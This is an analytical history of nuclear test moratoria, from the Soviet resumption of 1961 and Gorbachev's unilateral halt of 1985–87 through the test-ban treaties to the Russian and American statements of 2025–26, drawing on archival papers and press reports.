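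The 50 Mt bomb of 30 October was the exception. A bomber dropped it by parachute over Novaya Zemlya, in the Arctic, and it exploded 4,000 metres up. The designers had intended it to yield 100 Mt, but for the test Sakharov replaced some of its uranium with lead, which halved the yield and greatly reduced the fallout. Viktor Adamsky and Yuri Smirnov, physicists who worked on the bomb, wrote in the bulletin of the Cold War International History Project that 97% of its energy came from fusion.

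Soviet designers disagreed about how much they had learned from the test. Leonid Feoktistov, from a rival laboratory, thought the bomb was just bigger and heavier than earlier ones. Adamsky, Smirnov and their colleague Yuri Trutnev answered that the design was complex and could have failed in many ways. Sakharov had hoped to learn enough from the series that the country would never need to test in the atmosphere again.

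According to a history of American testing by Blades and Siracusa, which McDonnell cites, the United States learned little from its first series of underground tests, called NOUGAT, because the laboratories had put it together at short notice and with poor instruments. In October the Air Force was asking for tests of warheads it later fitted to its Minuteman missiles. The laboratories wanted to resume atmospheric tests, both of very large weapons and of a range of battlefield ones. They got much of what they wanted from the Pacific series of 1962, which also included live firings of naval weapons and a group of high-altitude explosions.

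At a meeting in Bermuda in December 1961, Kennedy and Macmillan considered what the Soviet series had achieved. Their experts agreed that the United States was still ahead overall, but that the Soviet Union could overtake it in two or three years if the Americans did not test in the atmosphere. They worried most about missile defence. By April 1962 analysts in Washington thought even that fear was exaggerated. They expected the Soviet Union to make solid progress towards an anti-missile weapon but to be able to defend only a few key places, such as Moscow, and they thought American missiles carrying decoys could get through. If these estimates were right, the Soviet Union gained useful data and a frightening display by resuming atmospheric tests eight months before the United States, but eight months was too short for the Americans to lose their lead.

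### Why Khrushchev ended the halt

Khrushchev had several possible reasons for resuming tests, and they arose at very different times. A motive that had existed for years cannot by itself explain why he acted in the summer of 1961.

| Suggested cause | When it arose | Time before the Kremlin meeting of 10 July 1961 |
|---|---|---|
| A plan to deceive the West from the start | By November 1958 | 32 months |
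| French tests | 13 February 1960 to 25 April 1961 | 17 months to 11 weeks |
| Deadlock in the inspection talks | The Troika proposal of 21 March 1961 | 16 weeks |
| The renewed Berlin crisis | The Vienna summit of 3–4 June 1961 | 5 weeks |
| Weakness in long-range missiles | Throughout the halt | No single date |
| Pressure from soldiers and scientists | Throughout the halt | No single date |

Khrushchev misled McCloy in July and August and let the Geneva talks go on, but he probably had not been planning to resume testing since the halt began. Many Americans believed he had. Time's cover story *Nikita Khrushchev* (1961), published a week after the first test, accused him of "feigning loyalty" to the talks while he promised for months not to test first. But preparing a surprise did not take almost three years, and if he had always intended to end the halt with a giant bomb, he would hardly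 have left his designers less than four months to build it.

The French tests do not explain the Soviet resumption well. On 15 May 1961, three weeks after France's most recent test, the Soviet Union warned that it might have to resume testing if France continued. But France did not test again before the Soviet Union did, as Charles Stelle, the acting American negotiator, pointed out in Geneva on 9 September.

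McDonnell blames the collapse largely on the failure to agree about inspection. Once a permanent ban looked impossible, he argues, both governments turned to the short-term advantages of testing and of shifting the blame to the other side. This describes Kennedy very well after Vienna, but there is less evidence for it on the Soviet side. Stelle thought Soviet diplomats obstructed the talks because their government had already decided to test. But the Troika proposal came almost four months before the Kremlin meeting, and Soviet officials also had another motive for it, since they were angry at how the United Nations secretary-general had acted in the Congo. The deadlock probably gave Khrushchev less reason to keep the halt, but no strong reason to end it that summer.

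Khrushchev opened the Kremlin meeting by announcing his own plan to resume testing, and he silenced the man who argued against it. Yet he told McCloy in July 1961, and repeated in his memoirs, that the military and the scientists had pushed him into testing. Some of the scientists were certainly keen. One proposed the 100 Mt bomb at the meeting, apparently when Khrushchev asked for ideas.

Pressure from the American laboratories and their allies may also have influenced Khrushchev, because much of it was public. Holifield's appeal, the Gallup poll and the formal warning of 17 June were all signs that the United States would soon resume testing. According to Ogle, Khrushchev told McCloy that he had cheered up his scientists by predicting that it would. He expected the tests too early, since Kennedy was thinking of 1962 at the earliest, but American policy was moving towards testing.

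If Khrushchev expected the Americans to test, however, he had a good reason to wait and let them take the blame. By testing first, he gave up the advantage his August 1959 pledge had given him, so something must have made testing in the autumn of 1961 more important to him than keeping that advantage.

The Berlin crisis is the most likely reason the Soviet Union resumed testing, and Wellerstein calls it the real instigator. Khrushchev had just renewed his threat to the city and wanted to look tough to a new US president he judged weak. He had hardly any missiles in place that could reach the United States, but enormous test explosions let him appear strong before he did. Even a year later, during the Cuban missile crisis, the United States had at least nine times as many deliverable nuclear warheads as the Soviet Union.

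Khrushchev's own explanation also concerned Berlin. According to Realtime1960s' *Khrushchev Blames West for Soviet Nuclear Tests*, he said on 9 September that he had resumed testing "with an aching heart" because the West was threatening war over his proposed German peace treaty. The order of events does not entirely support this explanation. Kennedy had already increased military spending that spring, but he did not announce his main build-up over Berlin until 25 July, two weeks after the Kremlin meeting.

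The Berlin crisis also doesn't explain why there were so many tests. Khrushchev needed only a few very large explosions to frighten the West, but the Soviet Union carried out 59. Most of those must have been for the weapon designers, who would have wanted them even without a crisis. Khrushchev probably ended the halt when he did because of Berlin, but the designers' untested work shaped the testing that followed.

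### Kennedy's refusal to try again

In November 1961, the month it finished its test series, the Soviet Union proposed another halt. A treaty would ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and an indefinite moratorium would cover underground tests while the governments worked out a control system. There would be no inspections. The timing suited Moscow, as it had in March 1958, because the Americans had not yet begun their own atmospheric series. The United States and Britain rejected the proposal early in 1962.

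Macmillan, who was appalled by the waste and danger of the arms race, had urged Kennedy in Bermuda to appeal personally to Khrushchev. Kennedy feared this would limit his freedom to test. On 2 March 1962 he announced in a televised address that the United States would resume testing in the atmosphere in late April unless the Soviet Union first accepted a treaty with effective verification. He added that he would never again offer an uninspected moratorium. In early April he and Macmillan tried once more to persuade Khrushchev to accept international verification in principle. They failed, and on 18 April Kennedy authorised the tests.

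Inspection would not have prevented what happened in 1961. The Soviet preparations caused no tremors that would have led inspectors to them, and the Soviet Union announced its tests before carrying them out. To protect itself against an announced withdrawal like this, the United States would have had to stay ready to test throughout a halt. Kennedy rejected that option in the same address, arguing that a free country could not keep its best scientists and its large laboratories on standby for experiments that might never take place.

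## How the Soviet Union held its halt alone from 1985 to 1987

By 1 January 1986, when the first term of the Soviet halt ended, the United States had conducted nine tests since August and had said it would conduct more. Gorbachev could have resumed testing that day without breaking his promise, but he renewed it. He renewed it again in May, a month after his government had announced that the halt was over.

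| Date | What Moscow announced | How |
|---|---|---|
| 15 January 1986 | Halt extended to 31 March | In Gorbachev's plan to abolish nuclear weapons by 2000 |
| 13 March | Halt to continue after 31 March until the next American test | Letter to the leaders of six countries |
| 11 April | Soviet Union no longer bound | Government statement |
| 14 May | Halt renewed to 6 August | Television speech about Chernobyl |
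| 18 August | Halt renewed to 1 January 1987 | Television speech |
| 18 December | Tests to resume after the first American test of 1987 | Government statement |

### From a date to a condition

The January extension gave Washington about eleven weeks to change its mind. The United States did not test for most of that time. *Nuclear explosions*, a chapter by Fieldhouse and Norris in the 1987 yearbook of the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, dates the first American test of 1986 to 22 March.

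By then Gorbachev had changed the terms of his promise. The leaders of Argentina, Greece, India, Mexico, Sweden and Tanzania had urged him and Reagan not to test before their next summit. He replied on 13 March that the Soviet Union would not test until the United States next tested a nuclear device. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Won’t Test A-Arms if U.S. Doesn’t* quotes him as adding that his country had "paid a certain price", both military and economic. The economic loss presumably came from giving up civil explosions, which the halt also ruled out.

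The new promise was easier to end than the old one, although it sounded more generous because it had no end date. Until then, the Soviet Union had set a fixed end date for its halt and kept to it through every American test. Now a single American test would free the Soviet Union to resume testing, and Reagan had again refused a mutual halt the day before.

The United States tested nine days later. According to the newspaper's account of the letter, that test should have ended the halt. Moscow held that the new condition applied only after 31 March, and the Los Angeles Times reported on 25 March that the Soviet Union would not test at least until then. Gorbachev confirmed this on television on 29 March. He also proposed a special meeting with Reagan in Europe to discuss a test ban, which Washington dismissed.

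### The condition fails

The United States carried out its next test, Mighty Oak, on 10 April, after postponing it twice. The following day the Soviet government declared itself "free from the unilateral commitment" not to test, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets to Resume A-Tests in Wake of U.S. Blasts*. It did not say when it would resume testing, but Marshal Akhromeyev, the chief of the general staff, confirmed a few days later that it intended to. According to the Los Angeles Times, he said the halt had set back Soviet military power, but that the political gains outweighed the "purely military setback".

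The promise had lapsed, but the Soviet Union did not test for another ten and a half months. The United States carried out 15 more tests during that time.

Preparing an explosion takes time, which explains some of that delay. But a White House spokesman said on 11 April that the Soviets had been making preparations for some time, so they could probably have tested that spring. On 26 April, a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine and spread radioactive material across Europe. Even a well-contained underground test would have been hard to explain abroad in the weeks that followed. Gorbachev announced a new halt on 14 May, in his television address on the accident. The timing suggests that Chernobyl was decisive, though the political gains Akhromeyev had described were already a reason to continue.

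The renewal made the April threat look empty. Moscow had said that one more American test would end the halt, but five weeks after the United States tested, Moscow renewed it. The threat had never given Reagan much reason to stop, though. His government had not asked the Soviet Union to refrain, and its spokesmen treated Soviet testing as the Soviet Union's own business. The people Gorbachev could hope to influence were those in the West who wanted both countries to stop. To them, continuing the halt after its condition was no longer met was better evidence of Soviet intentions than ending it at the first opportunity.

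### Persuading the Soviet public

The May promise expired on 6 August, and for 12 days the Soviet Union again had no promise in force. On 18 August Gorbachev went on television to renew it until the end of the year. He said the Soviet Union and the United States could quickly agree to end nuclear tests and sign the agreement at a summit "this very year".

Two days later the Foreign Broadcast Information Service, the American agency that monitored foreign media, analysed the speech. Its analysts concluded, in a report held in the Reagan Library's *USSR* file, that Gorbachev was mainly addressing Reagan's critics in Western Europe and the United States. But they also noticed how hard he worked to justify himself at home. He spoke of a "justified note of alarm" in letters from Soviet citizens, who asked whether their country was becoming less secure while the United States kept testing in Nevada.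 He had mentioned such letters in March too.

The day after the speech, the Central Committee summoned senior people from the Soviet media and public organisations to instruct them on how to present the decision. The party leaders who attended dealt mostly with domestic affairs, which the analysts took as a sign that the leadership was worried about opinion at home. The government also sponsored peace rallies. *Kremlin sponsors peace rallies* (1986), an article in the New Zealand newspaper *The Press*, describes an open letter from Soviet war veterans to American ones in *Pravda*, the Communist Party's newspaper.

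Gorbachev also complained that the United States deliberately timed its tests to follow Soviet announcements. The dates offer little support for this. The next American test after the January extension came more than nine weeks later. The tests of 22 March and 21 May did come about a week after Soviet announcements, but the United States was testing more than once a month by then, so some tests would have fallen that close to an announcement by chance.

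### What the halt cost

The Soviet government kept a count of American tests. In his August speech Gorbachev put it at 18, three of which Washington had not announced. By 18 December the Soviet count was 24, with four unannounced. The official American list, which now includes tests that were secret at the time, matches exactly. The United States conducted two more tests before the Soviet Union resumed testing.

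At its 1984 pace of 27 tests a year, the Soviet Union would have carried out about 43 tests in those 19 months. It had not done them in advance, though some Americans suspected it had. In April 1986 the Soviet news agency TASS gave a yearly total of Soviet explosions for the first time, reporting nine for 1985, all before the halt. At the 1984 pace there would have been about 15 by late July. Several of the nine may have been rushed through just before the halt, but they could hardly have replaced a year and a half of testing.

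Soviet officials said openly that the halt was doing harm. Colonel-General Nikolai Chervov, the general staff's spokesman on arms control, told Budapest radio in June that a country that stops testing while its rival continues "falls significantly behind". In August Vadim Zagladin, a senior party official, told a Prague newspaper that the halt was a "risky step". Both men were speaking for the government to foreign audiences, and a government that wants credit for a sacrifice has reason to exaggerate it. A remark by the outspoken commentator Aleksandr Bovin is harder to dismiss. He praised the halt's renewal in May on Soviet television but said he was "not very sure that our military comrades are happy about it".

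The halt reduced the number of nuclear tests worldwide, though only the Soviet Union tested less. Fieldhouse and Norris counted 23 explosions in 1986, the fewest since 1960. Britain tested once that year, in Nevada, and France tested eight times in the Pacific. American and Soviet experts met three times in Geneva between July and November to discuss testing, but made little progress.

### The votes in Congress

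The halt most clearly affected the argument in Congress, where some members could now propose matching a Soviet promise, though some did not need the halt to persuade them. On 26 February 1986 the House of Representatives voted 268 to 148 to urge Reagan to submit the treaties of 1974 and 1976 for ratification. But the resolution was not binding, and the Los Angeles Times' *House Urges Ratification of Nuclear Test Pacts* notes that the Senate had passed an almost identical one by 77 to 22 two years earlier, before Gorbachev came to power.

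On 8 August the House went much further, voting 234 to 155 for a one-year ban on American tests above 1 kt, to begin on 1 January 1987. The ban would apply only if the Soviet Union kept to its own halt and accepted monitoring equipment at its test sites. Neither chamber had approved a binding halt before, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House OKs Atom Test Moratorium* (1986). Some supporters, such as Les Aspin, the chairman of the Armed Services Committee, wanted to find out whether the Soviet offer was serious. "Let's call the cards on them," he said. Richard Gephardt argued that the United States already had more accurate weapons and would gain from stopping, much as James Killian had argued in 1958.

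The Soviet promise expired two days before the House voted. Ten days after the vote, Gorbachev renewed the promise until 1 January, the day the American ban would have begun. He may have chosen the date for that reason, since Soviet media emphasized the support in Congress, but he had also ended the halt's first term on 1 January.

The vote was also part of a wider revolt against Reagan's arms policy. In the same few weeks, the House voted to cut spending on his missile defences and to keep the United States within the limits of an unratified arms treaty. Many members might have supported a testing halt even if the Soviet Union had not stopped testing, but they could hardly have made it conditional on a Soviet halt.

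The Senate was more cautious. On 7 August it voted 64 to 35 for a non-binding resolution calling for new talks on a complete test ban. It voted 61 to 33 against John Kerry's proposal to ban tests of the nuclear-powered X-ray laser while the Soviet halt lasted.

Reagan answered the House in a radio address on 16 August (Reagan Library, 1986). He asked whether the majority had forgotten that the Soviet Union had "smashed" the earlier moratorium with tests "prepared in secret even as the United States relied upon a Soviet promise". His officials had left the Soviet tests of 1961 out of their draft reply to Gorbachev a year before, but now that Congress might force him to stop testing, he made them his main argument against the ban. He also threatened to veto the defence bill that contained it.

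In October, just before Reagan met Gorbachev at Reykjavik in Iceland, the House gave up the most serious attempt to impose a test ban on the United States. The approaching summit, which Gorbachev had hoped would produce a ban, helped Reagan defeat the attempt. The White House had worried that the dispute would give Gorbachev a "false impression of a divided America" (statement of 10 October, Reagan Library, 1986). Thomas O'Neill, the Speaker of the House, said he had given ground because Congress "cannot sit at the bargaining table in Iceland" (news summary, Reagan Library, 1986). In exchange, Reagan promised to ask the Senate to ratify the two old treaties, which his spokesman, Larry Speakes, admitted did not substantially change American policy.

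### The exit papers of December 1986

Before the leadership had formally approved an end to the halt, Soviet officials hinted that it was coming. In November Andronik Petrosyants, the chairman of the state atomic energy committee, said in Geneva that the Soviet Union would not resume testing if the United States stopped before 1 January. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Indicate Nuclear Testing Will Resume* (1986) also cites Soviet diplomats there, who said the military thought another extension would endanger national security.

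Two secret papers dated 8 December show how the leadership planned to resume testing. The Wilson Center's *Proposal on the Expiration of the Unilateral Soviet Moratorium on Nuclear Testing* (1986) is a translation of a memorandum to the Communist Party's Central Committee. Its five signatories were Lev Zaykov, who oversaw the arms industry; Sergei Sokolov, the defence minister; Anatoly Dobrynin, a former ambassador to Washington who then ran the party's International Department; Maksimov; and Ryabov.

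A draft resolution of the same date, the Wilson Center's *Communist Party of the Soviet Union Central Committee Resolution* (1986), names KGB head Viktor Chebrikov and foreign minister Shevardnadze as two further authors. Their signatures are not on the memorandum, perhaps only because they had not yet signed that copy. If the resolution is right, diplomats as well as soldiers backed the proposal.

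The paper said that the halt had been of great political importance even though the United States had refused to join. But the United States had carried out 23 tests in the meantime, and the paper warned that further restraint "might cause harm to our security" and would have "certain political costs", which it did not describe. This was milder than Chervov's and Akhromeyev's public statements, because the paper warned of damage that might follow if the halt continued and did not claim that it had already done any.

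They then proposed a way to resume testing without losing the goodwill the halt had earned. In 1987 the Soviet Union would test at roughly its rate before the halt, but only after the first American test of the year. It would also offer to stop again whenever the United States did. Nobody in Moscow could have expected the United States to go through 1987 without a test, so the condition affected only when Soviet testing would resume and who would be blamed for it. The officials took care to keep the advantage of testing second, which Khrushchev had given up in 1961.

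They planned the publicity in similar detail. They suggested making the announcement on 11 or 18 December, both Thursdays, because Western media published their fullest analysis of world events at the end of the week. The draft resolution ordered press conferences in Washington and New York and asked the party's International Department to seek support through foreign parties and peace movements. It also gave the defence ministry and the government's military-industrial commission a week to submit proposals for the 1987 tests. The Soviet Union was therefore planning its tests about two months before the American explosion that it later said had forced it to resume testing.

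The government published its statement on 18 December. Gorbachev had announced the earlier extensions on television, but this time an announcer read the text. The statement said the Soviet Union could not "show unilateral restraint indefinitely" but would stop testing again "on any day of any month" if the United States did, the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Will End Freeze on Nuclear Arms Tests* reports. It described the decision as "dictated exclusively by security interests", although the memorandum had also mentioned political costs. A White House spokesman replied that whether the Soviets resumed testing was "their business".

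### The tests of February 1987

The United States carried out its first test of 1987 on 3 February. House Democrats unanimously condemned it and called on Reagan to postpone further tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House Democratic Caucus Condemns U.S. Nuclear Test*. Gorbachev said that he was no longer bound by the Soviet moratorium.

The Soviet Union waited another 23 days before testing. Shortly before the test, it ordered the American scientists at the seismic stations in Kazakhstan to switch off their equipment for at least three days, according to a member of their group cited in NZPA's *Soviets to resume N-testing*. The stations would have recorded the explosion at close range, so the Soviet Union was not yet willing to let the Americans monitor its tests.

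The explosion, with a yield below 20 kt, took place at Semipalatinsk on the morning of 26 February. Major General Gely Batenin, a defence ministry spokesman, told reporters that it was not the first of a series and that the Soviet Union would carry out only a minimum number of tests. The Los Angeles Times' *A-Test Not Part of Series* (1987) reports that he said "the button which controls our test ranges" was in Washington. By 18 September the Soviet Union had tested 16 times.

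A well-placed Soviet source gave a different explanation in The Christian Science Monitor's *End to Soviet test ban*. He called the test mainly a "political explosion" with which Gorbachev wanted to show strength at home while his reforms faced resistance. He said both soldiers and civilians had been growing concerned about the halt. This may explain the reference to political costs in the December memorandum.

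### Propaganda or a costly signal

A costly signal is an action that persuades because a government with other intentions would be unwilling to take it. The first five months of the halt were not a strong signal of this kind, since a government that wanted only publicity could also have gone that long without testing. By April 1986 such a government also had an ideal opportunity to end the halt, because the United States had tested twice in three weeks and Moscow could have resumed testing and blamed Washington. Moscow's restraint for the rest of the year is the best evidence that Gorbachev wanted more than publicity.

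It is not conclusive, because the halt's publicity value was still growing. Chernobyl made a return to testing more embarrassing, and the House vote in August gave Moscow a new reason to wait. The December papers also show that officials thought constantly about how the halt looked abroad, but were willing to limit Soviet testing to protect that impression. Testing resumed without a surge like that of 1961, so the Soviet Union never made up for the tests it had missed. Either those tests were not very important, which would fit the slowdown in Soviet missile programmes, or the leadership chose to bear the loss. The memorandum proposed holding the number of tests down for political reasons, which suggests that the second explanation is at least partly right.

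The halt did change some minds. Bidgood and Revill cite the political scientist Alan Collins, who argues that Soviet persistence despite American refusals began to reduce Western distrust. They also cite Joshua Goldstein and John Freeman, who studied reciprocity between the great powers statistically and think the halt improved the Soviet image among the American public, allied countries and a few of Reagan's officials. In Congress, support for a joint halt outlasted the Soviet one. In May 1987 the House voted 234 to 187 to ban tests above 1 kt if the Soviet Union stopped again, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House Backs Ban on Anti-Satellite Tests*. Congress dropped the demand that November in another compromise with the White House.

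Reagan's government was much less likely to be persuaded by a halt. Gorbachev could weaken its doubts about his sincerity by extending the halt, but that gave Reagan no reason to think he needed fewer tests.

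## Test-ban treaties and moratoria after the two halts

Testing resumed after both halts, but a treaty came into force within four years of the end of each: the Limited Test Ban Treaty in 1963 and the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in 1990. The governments had other reasons to sign, and some of the ideas in the agreements were older than the halts, so the timing alone does not show that the halts led to the treaties.

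### The partial ban of 1963

The Limited Test Ban Treaty forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It allows underground tests if their radioactive debris stays inside the testing country. The treaty provides for no inspectors, and each government relies on its own instruments. Negotiators could do without inspectors because they had left underground tests out of the ban, and these were the only common kind of test they could not agree how to check.

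Eisenhower proposed an atmospheric test ban in April 1959. Khrushchev rejected one offered by Kennedy and Macmillan in September 1961 but accepted much the same terms in July 1963. By then the Soviet Union had carried out more than 130 further tests and the United States had finished its Pacific series, so neither had to cancel a series it was about to begin. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had also frightened both governments, and Khrushchev was quarrelling openly with China, which opposed the treaty. Any of these could explain why he changed his mind, and none resulted from the halt.

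The halt helped shape the treaty. It had accompanied the talks from the start, and in those talks Eisenhower made his 1959 offer and underground tests proved to be the main obstacle. The way the halt ended also mattered, because Kennedy had ruled out another uninspected moratorium and so could not cover underground tests with the kind of informal promise Khrushchev had suggested in 1960.

Kennedy made one conditional promise, on 10 June 1963, that the United States would not test in the atmosphere "so long as other states do not do so". Monitors could readily detect such tests, and neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had held one since the previous December. The promise had to last only eight weeks before the three governments signed the treaty on 5 August. A country must give three months' notice to withdraw from the treaty, whereas the Soviet Union gave two days' notice before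 it resumed testing in 1961.

### The safeguards

The Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the treaty on condition that the United States adopt four safeguards. It would test actively underground, maintain strong weapons laboratories, stay ready to resume atmospheric tests promptly, and improve its monitoring of other countries. Kennedy agreed, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

The readiness safeguard addressed the weakness that the Soviet resumption had exposed. The United States equipped Johnston Atoll in the Pacific for atmospheric tests and fitted out aircraft as flying laboratories, but it cut back these preparations in the 1970s. The partial ban also met Kennedy's objection to keeping scientists on standby, because it still allowed them to work on underground tests.

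For the same reason, the treaty did little to slow weapon design. According to the official lists, the United States carried out about 750 tests after the end of 1962 and the Soviet Union 494, more than two-thirds of each country's total. The safeguards made the treaty acceptable to the American military by protecting much of the activity that a complete ban would have stopped.

### The Joint Verification Experiment

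In September 1987, after the inconclusive expert meetings of 1986, Shultz and Shevardnadze agreed to hold formal talks in stages. The two countries would first work out how to verify the treaties of 1974 and 1976, then discuss lower limits on tests, and only at the end stop testing altogether. Washington had wanted this order since 1985, while Gorbachev had wanted to halt testing first.

Arguments over Soviet cheating stalled the Threshold Test Ban of 1974 in the Senate, Michael Krepon recalls in *The return of nuclear testing?*, Arms Control Wonk's collection of articles by specialists. Much of the argument was about how to convert the seismic magnitudes of Soviet tests into yields. To settle it, each side needed to measure a large explosion on the other's territory without relying on distant seismographs.

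In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, Soviet scientists went to Nevada to measure an American test on 17 August, and Americans went to Semipalatinsk to measure a Soviet test on 14 September. Each explosion was meant to yield between 100 kt and the Threshold Test Ban Treaty's limit of 150 kt. For the method the Americans preferred, technicians lowered a cable into a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and electrical pulses sent down the cable showed how much of it was left at each moment. A larger explosion drives the shock wave outwards faster, so the scientists could calculate the yield and compare it with the signals that distant stations had recorded.

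In June 1990 the two governments signed new verification rules. Each could measure the other's tests in this way if they were planned to exceed 50 kt, and could send inspectors to any test above 35 kt. The Senate then approved the treaty by 98 votes to none, and it came into force on 11 December. By then the Soviet Union had carried out its last test, so American inspectors never used the new rules on a Soviet explosion.

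Gorbachev's halt probably deserves little credit for the experiment itself. The experiment resembled Reagan's test-site invitation of July 1985, and that idea predated the halt. The December 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles had also made foreign inspectors a normal part of arms control. The halt did contribute to the ratification, since Reagan had promised, in his 1986 bargain with the House, to seek it. But the halt was meant to end all testing, and the two countries instead agreed on better ways to measure tests that would continue.

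### How the halts of 1990–92 began

| Country | Last test before its halt | How the halt began |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 24 October 1990 | Gorbachev announced a one-year halt on 5 October 1991 |
| France | 15 July 1991 | President Mitterrand suspended tests in April 1992 |
| Britain | 26 November 1991 | It tested in Nevada, so the American law stopped it too |
| United States | 23 September 1992 | Congress passed a law, which Bush signed on 2 October 1992 |
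| China | 29 July 1996 | The government announced a halt the same day |

The last Soviet test, on the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya, used eight charges with a total yield of 70 kt, according to Panamericana's *Rusia lanza advertencia sobre el reinicio de pruebas nucleares*. By then the government was struggling to test at all. A protest movement named Nevada–Semipalatinsk, after the American and Soviet test sites, had formed in Kazakhstan in 1989, and the Soviet Union did not test at Semipalatinsk after October of that year. Kazakhstan closed the site on 29 August 1991, after 456 tests there, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). When Gorbachev declared his halt five weeks later, the Soviet Union had not tested for almost a year and had lost its main site, so the promise required him to give up much less than the one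 he made in 1985.

The United States did not match this halt at first either. It kept testing for almost a year, until Congress forced it to stop.

David Cortright, who led the peace group SANE in the 1980s, traces the American law back to the Soviet halt of 1985. *How the United States achieved its de facto nuclear test ban* (Cortright, 2025) describes how SANE and the Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign responded to Gorbachev by petitioning for a joint halt and collected more than a million signatures in three months. In 1986 activists formed the American Peace Test, and thousands of people went to Nevada to protest. The House voted to cut off money for tests above 1 kt in 1986, 1987 and 1988, but the Senate never agreed. One of the Nevada protesters, Mike Kopetski, later entered Congress and helped introduce the 1992 bill.

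The failed halt and the successful one are linked by people who began campaigning in 1985 and were still campaigning in 1992, but this does not explain why they won in 1992. Cortright, who had organised campaigners himself, gives most of the credit to citizens and legislators, but the same campaign had already failed in the Senate three times. Since then the Soviet Union had stopped testing and dissolved, so senators who had worried in 1988 about falling behind Moscow no longer had to.

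The Senate passed the bill by 68 votes to 26. President George H. W. Bush opposed it, and his government had announced more tests the year before. But its sponsors had attached it to a spending bill that included money for his home state, Texas, a month before the presidential election.

The law banned all American tests until 1 July 1993. After that the president could hold up to 15, mainly to improve safety, if he gave Congress a plan for reaching a complete test ban by the end of September 1996. From then on, the United States could not test unless another country did so first. The exception covered any foreign state, so under the law's wording the ban ended when India tested in May 1998. Since then, the United States has refrained from testing as a matter of policy.

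Bill Clinton, who succeeded Bush, never used the 15 tests. In July 1993 he extended the halt for as long as no other nation tested. When China tested that October, Clinton ordered preparations for a possible American test but kept the halt in place, much as Eisenhower had after the Soviet tests of November 1958.

France broke off its halt after Jacques Chirac became president in 1995 and ordered a final series. It carried out six tests between September 1995 and January 1996. Hall (2026), in *30 years later*, wrongly lists France with the United States, Russia and Britain as having kept a moratorium since 1992, though the same article mentions that French and Chinese plans for final tests strained the treaty talks. The American and Russian halts survived the French and Chinese tests. In 1960 Moscow had treated French tests as a possible reason to end its own restraint, but by 1995 neither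 Washington nor Moscow wanted a reason to resume testing.

### Why these halts lasted

By 1992 the United States had finished or cancelled most of the arsenal renewal under way in 1985. The programme for the B90, the last nuclear bomb with a new designation until recently, ended in September 1991, according to UA.News' *US Senate committee adds $77 million for B94 nuclear bomb*. In July 1992 Bush limited tests to the safety and reliability of existing weapons. A halt therefore required the laboratories to give up much less than it would have in 1985.

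Three other supports came only after the halts had begun, so they can help explain why the halts lasted but not why they started. One was a substitute for testing: from the mid-1990s the United States paid for faster computers, large lasers and subcritical experiments, in which designers use fissile material without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. In August 1995, after his government had considered permitting yields of up to four pounds of TNT, Clinton announced that he would seek a ban on explosions of any size. He attached six safeguards, modelled on those of 1963, which included keeping the ability to test and the right to withdraw from the treaty if the government could no longer vouch for a vital weapon.

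Negotiators in Geneva failed to reach consensus on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in August 1996, so its supporters took the text to the United Nations General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September. The treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named countries ratify it, and nine of them have either not ratified it or withdrawn their ratification. The US Senate rejected it in 1999. Even so, the five older nuclear powers made a shared commitment by signing it, whereas in 1958 each government had made only its own declaration.

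The treaty also created a monitoring network on the scale the Geneva experts of 1958 had imagined. In November 2026 Robert Floyd, the head of the treaty's organisation, told Chernenko in the interview *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»* that the network was more than 90% ready and would have 337 stations and laboratories, 32 of them in Russia. On-site inspections cannot start until the treaty enters into force, but about 250 experts, including Russians, were rehearsing one in Namibia at the time.

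Since 1996 only India, Pakistan and North Korea have openly tested nuclear weapons, most recently North Korea in 2017. Nearly all the conditions that made restraint difficult in 1958 and 1985 had eased at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much the treaty or the monitoring network contributed on its own.

### Russia's withdrawal and Trump's order

Russia ratified the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 2000 and revoked its ratification in November 2023. According to *Договор, не испытанный временем*, in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, Russia said it wanted the same status as the United States, which had signed the treaty but never ratified it. Russia remained a signatory and continued to send data from its monitoring stations. It also promised not to test as long as the United States refrained, much as the Soviet Union had promised in August 1959.

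On 30 October 2025 Trump wrote that he had told the Department of War (his government's name for the Defense Department) to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, point out that the Department of Energy is responsible for testing warheads, and that some people took the order to mean missile tests. If it did mean warheads, it was an unusual conditional statement, because what it required depended on what Russia and China were doing. Trump said they were testing in secret. Chris Wright, the energy secretary, then said that the United States was not planning nuclear explosions "at this time".

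Putin replied on 5 November. Feshchuk (2026), in *МИД*, quotes him as saying that Russia had no plans to abandon its obligations, but would have to respond if the United States or another party to the treaty carried out full-scale nuclear tests. Putin also told officials to prepare proposals on whether to start getting ready for tests. Under this wording, a test by North Korea, which has not signed the treaty, would not release Russia from its promise, and it is unclear whether a very small American explosion would count as full-scale. A year later Mikhail Ulyanov, Russia's envoy in Vienna, repeated the threat without either qualification, referring only to nuclear tests by the United States or other states, according to Vedomosti's *Постпред России пригрозил ответом в случае возобновления ядерных испытаний в США* (2026).

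The United States could not test quickly. Cortright thinks preparing the Nevada site could take 18 months or more, depending on the test. In 1961, the United States fired a small device within 15 days of the first Soviet explosion. It may also have less to gain from testing than its rivals. Specialists interviewed in *Experts* (Losey, 2025) expect other countries to follow an American test and use the chance to catch up. James Killian made the same argument for a halt in 1958, and it applies more strongly to China, which has carried out only 45 tests.

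### Accusations about very small tests

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty forbids "any nuclear explosion" without defining one, so its text leaves open the question Los Alamos faced in 1960. The United States reads the treaty as a zero-yield ban, under which no experiment may produce a self-sustaining chain reaction. Its own hydronuclear experiments during the first halt would have broken that rule. Subcritical experiments are allowed. All three countries are active at their old test sites, where outsiders cannot easily tell subcritical experiments from hydronuclear ones.

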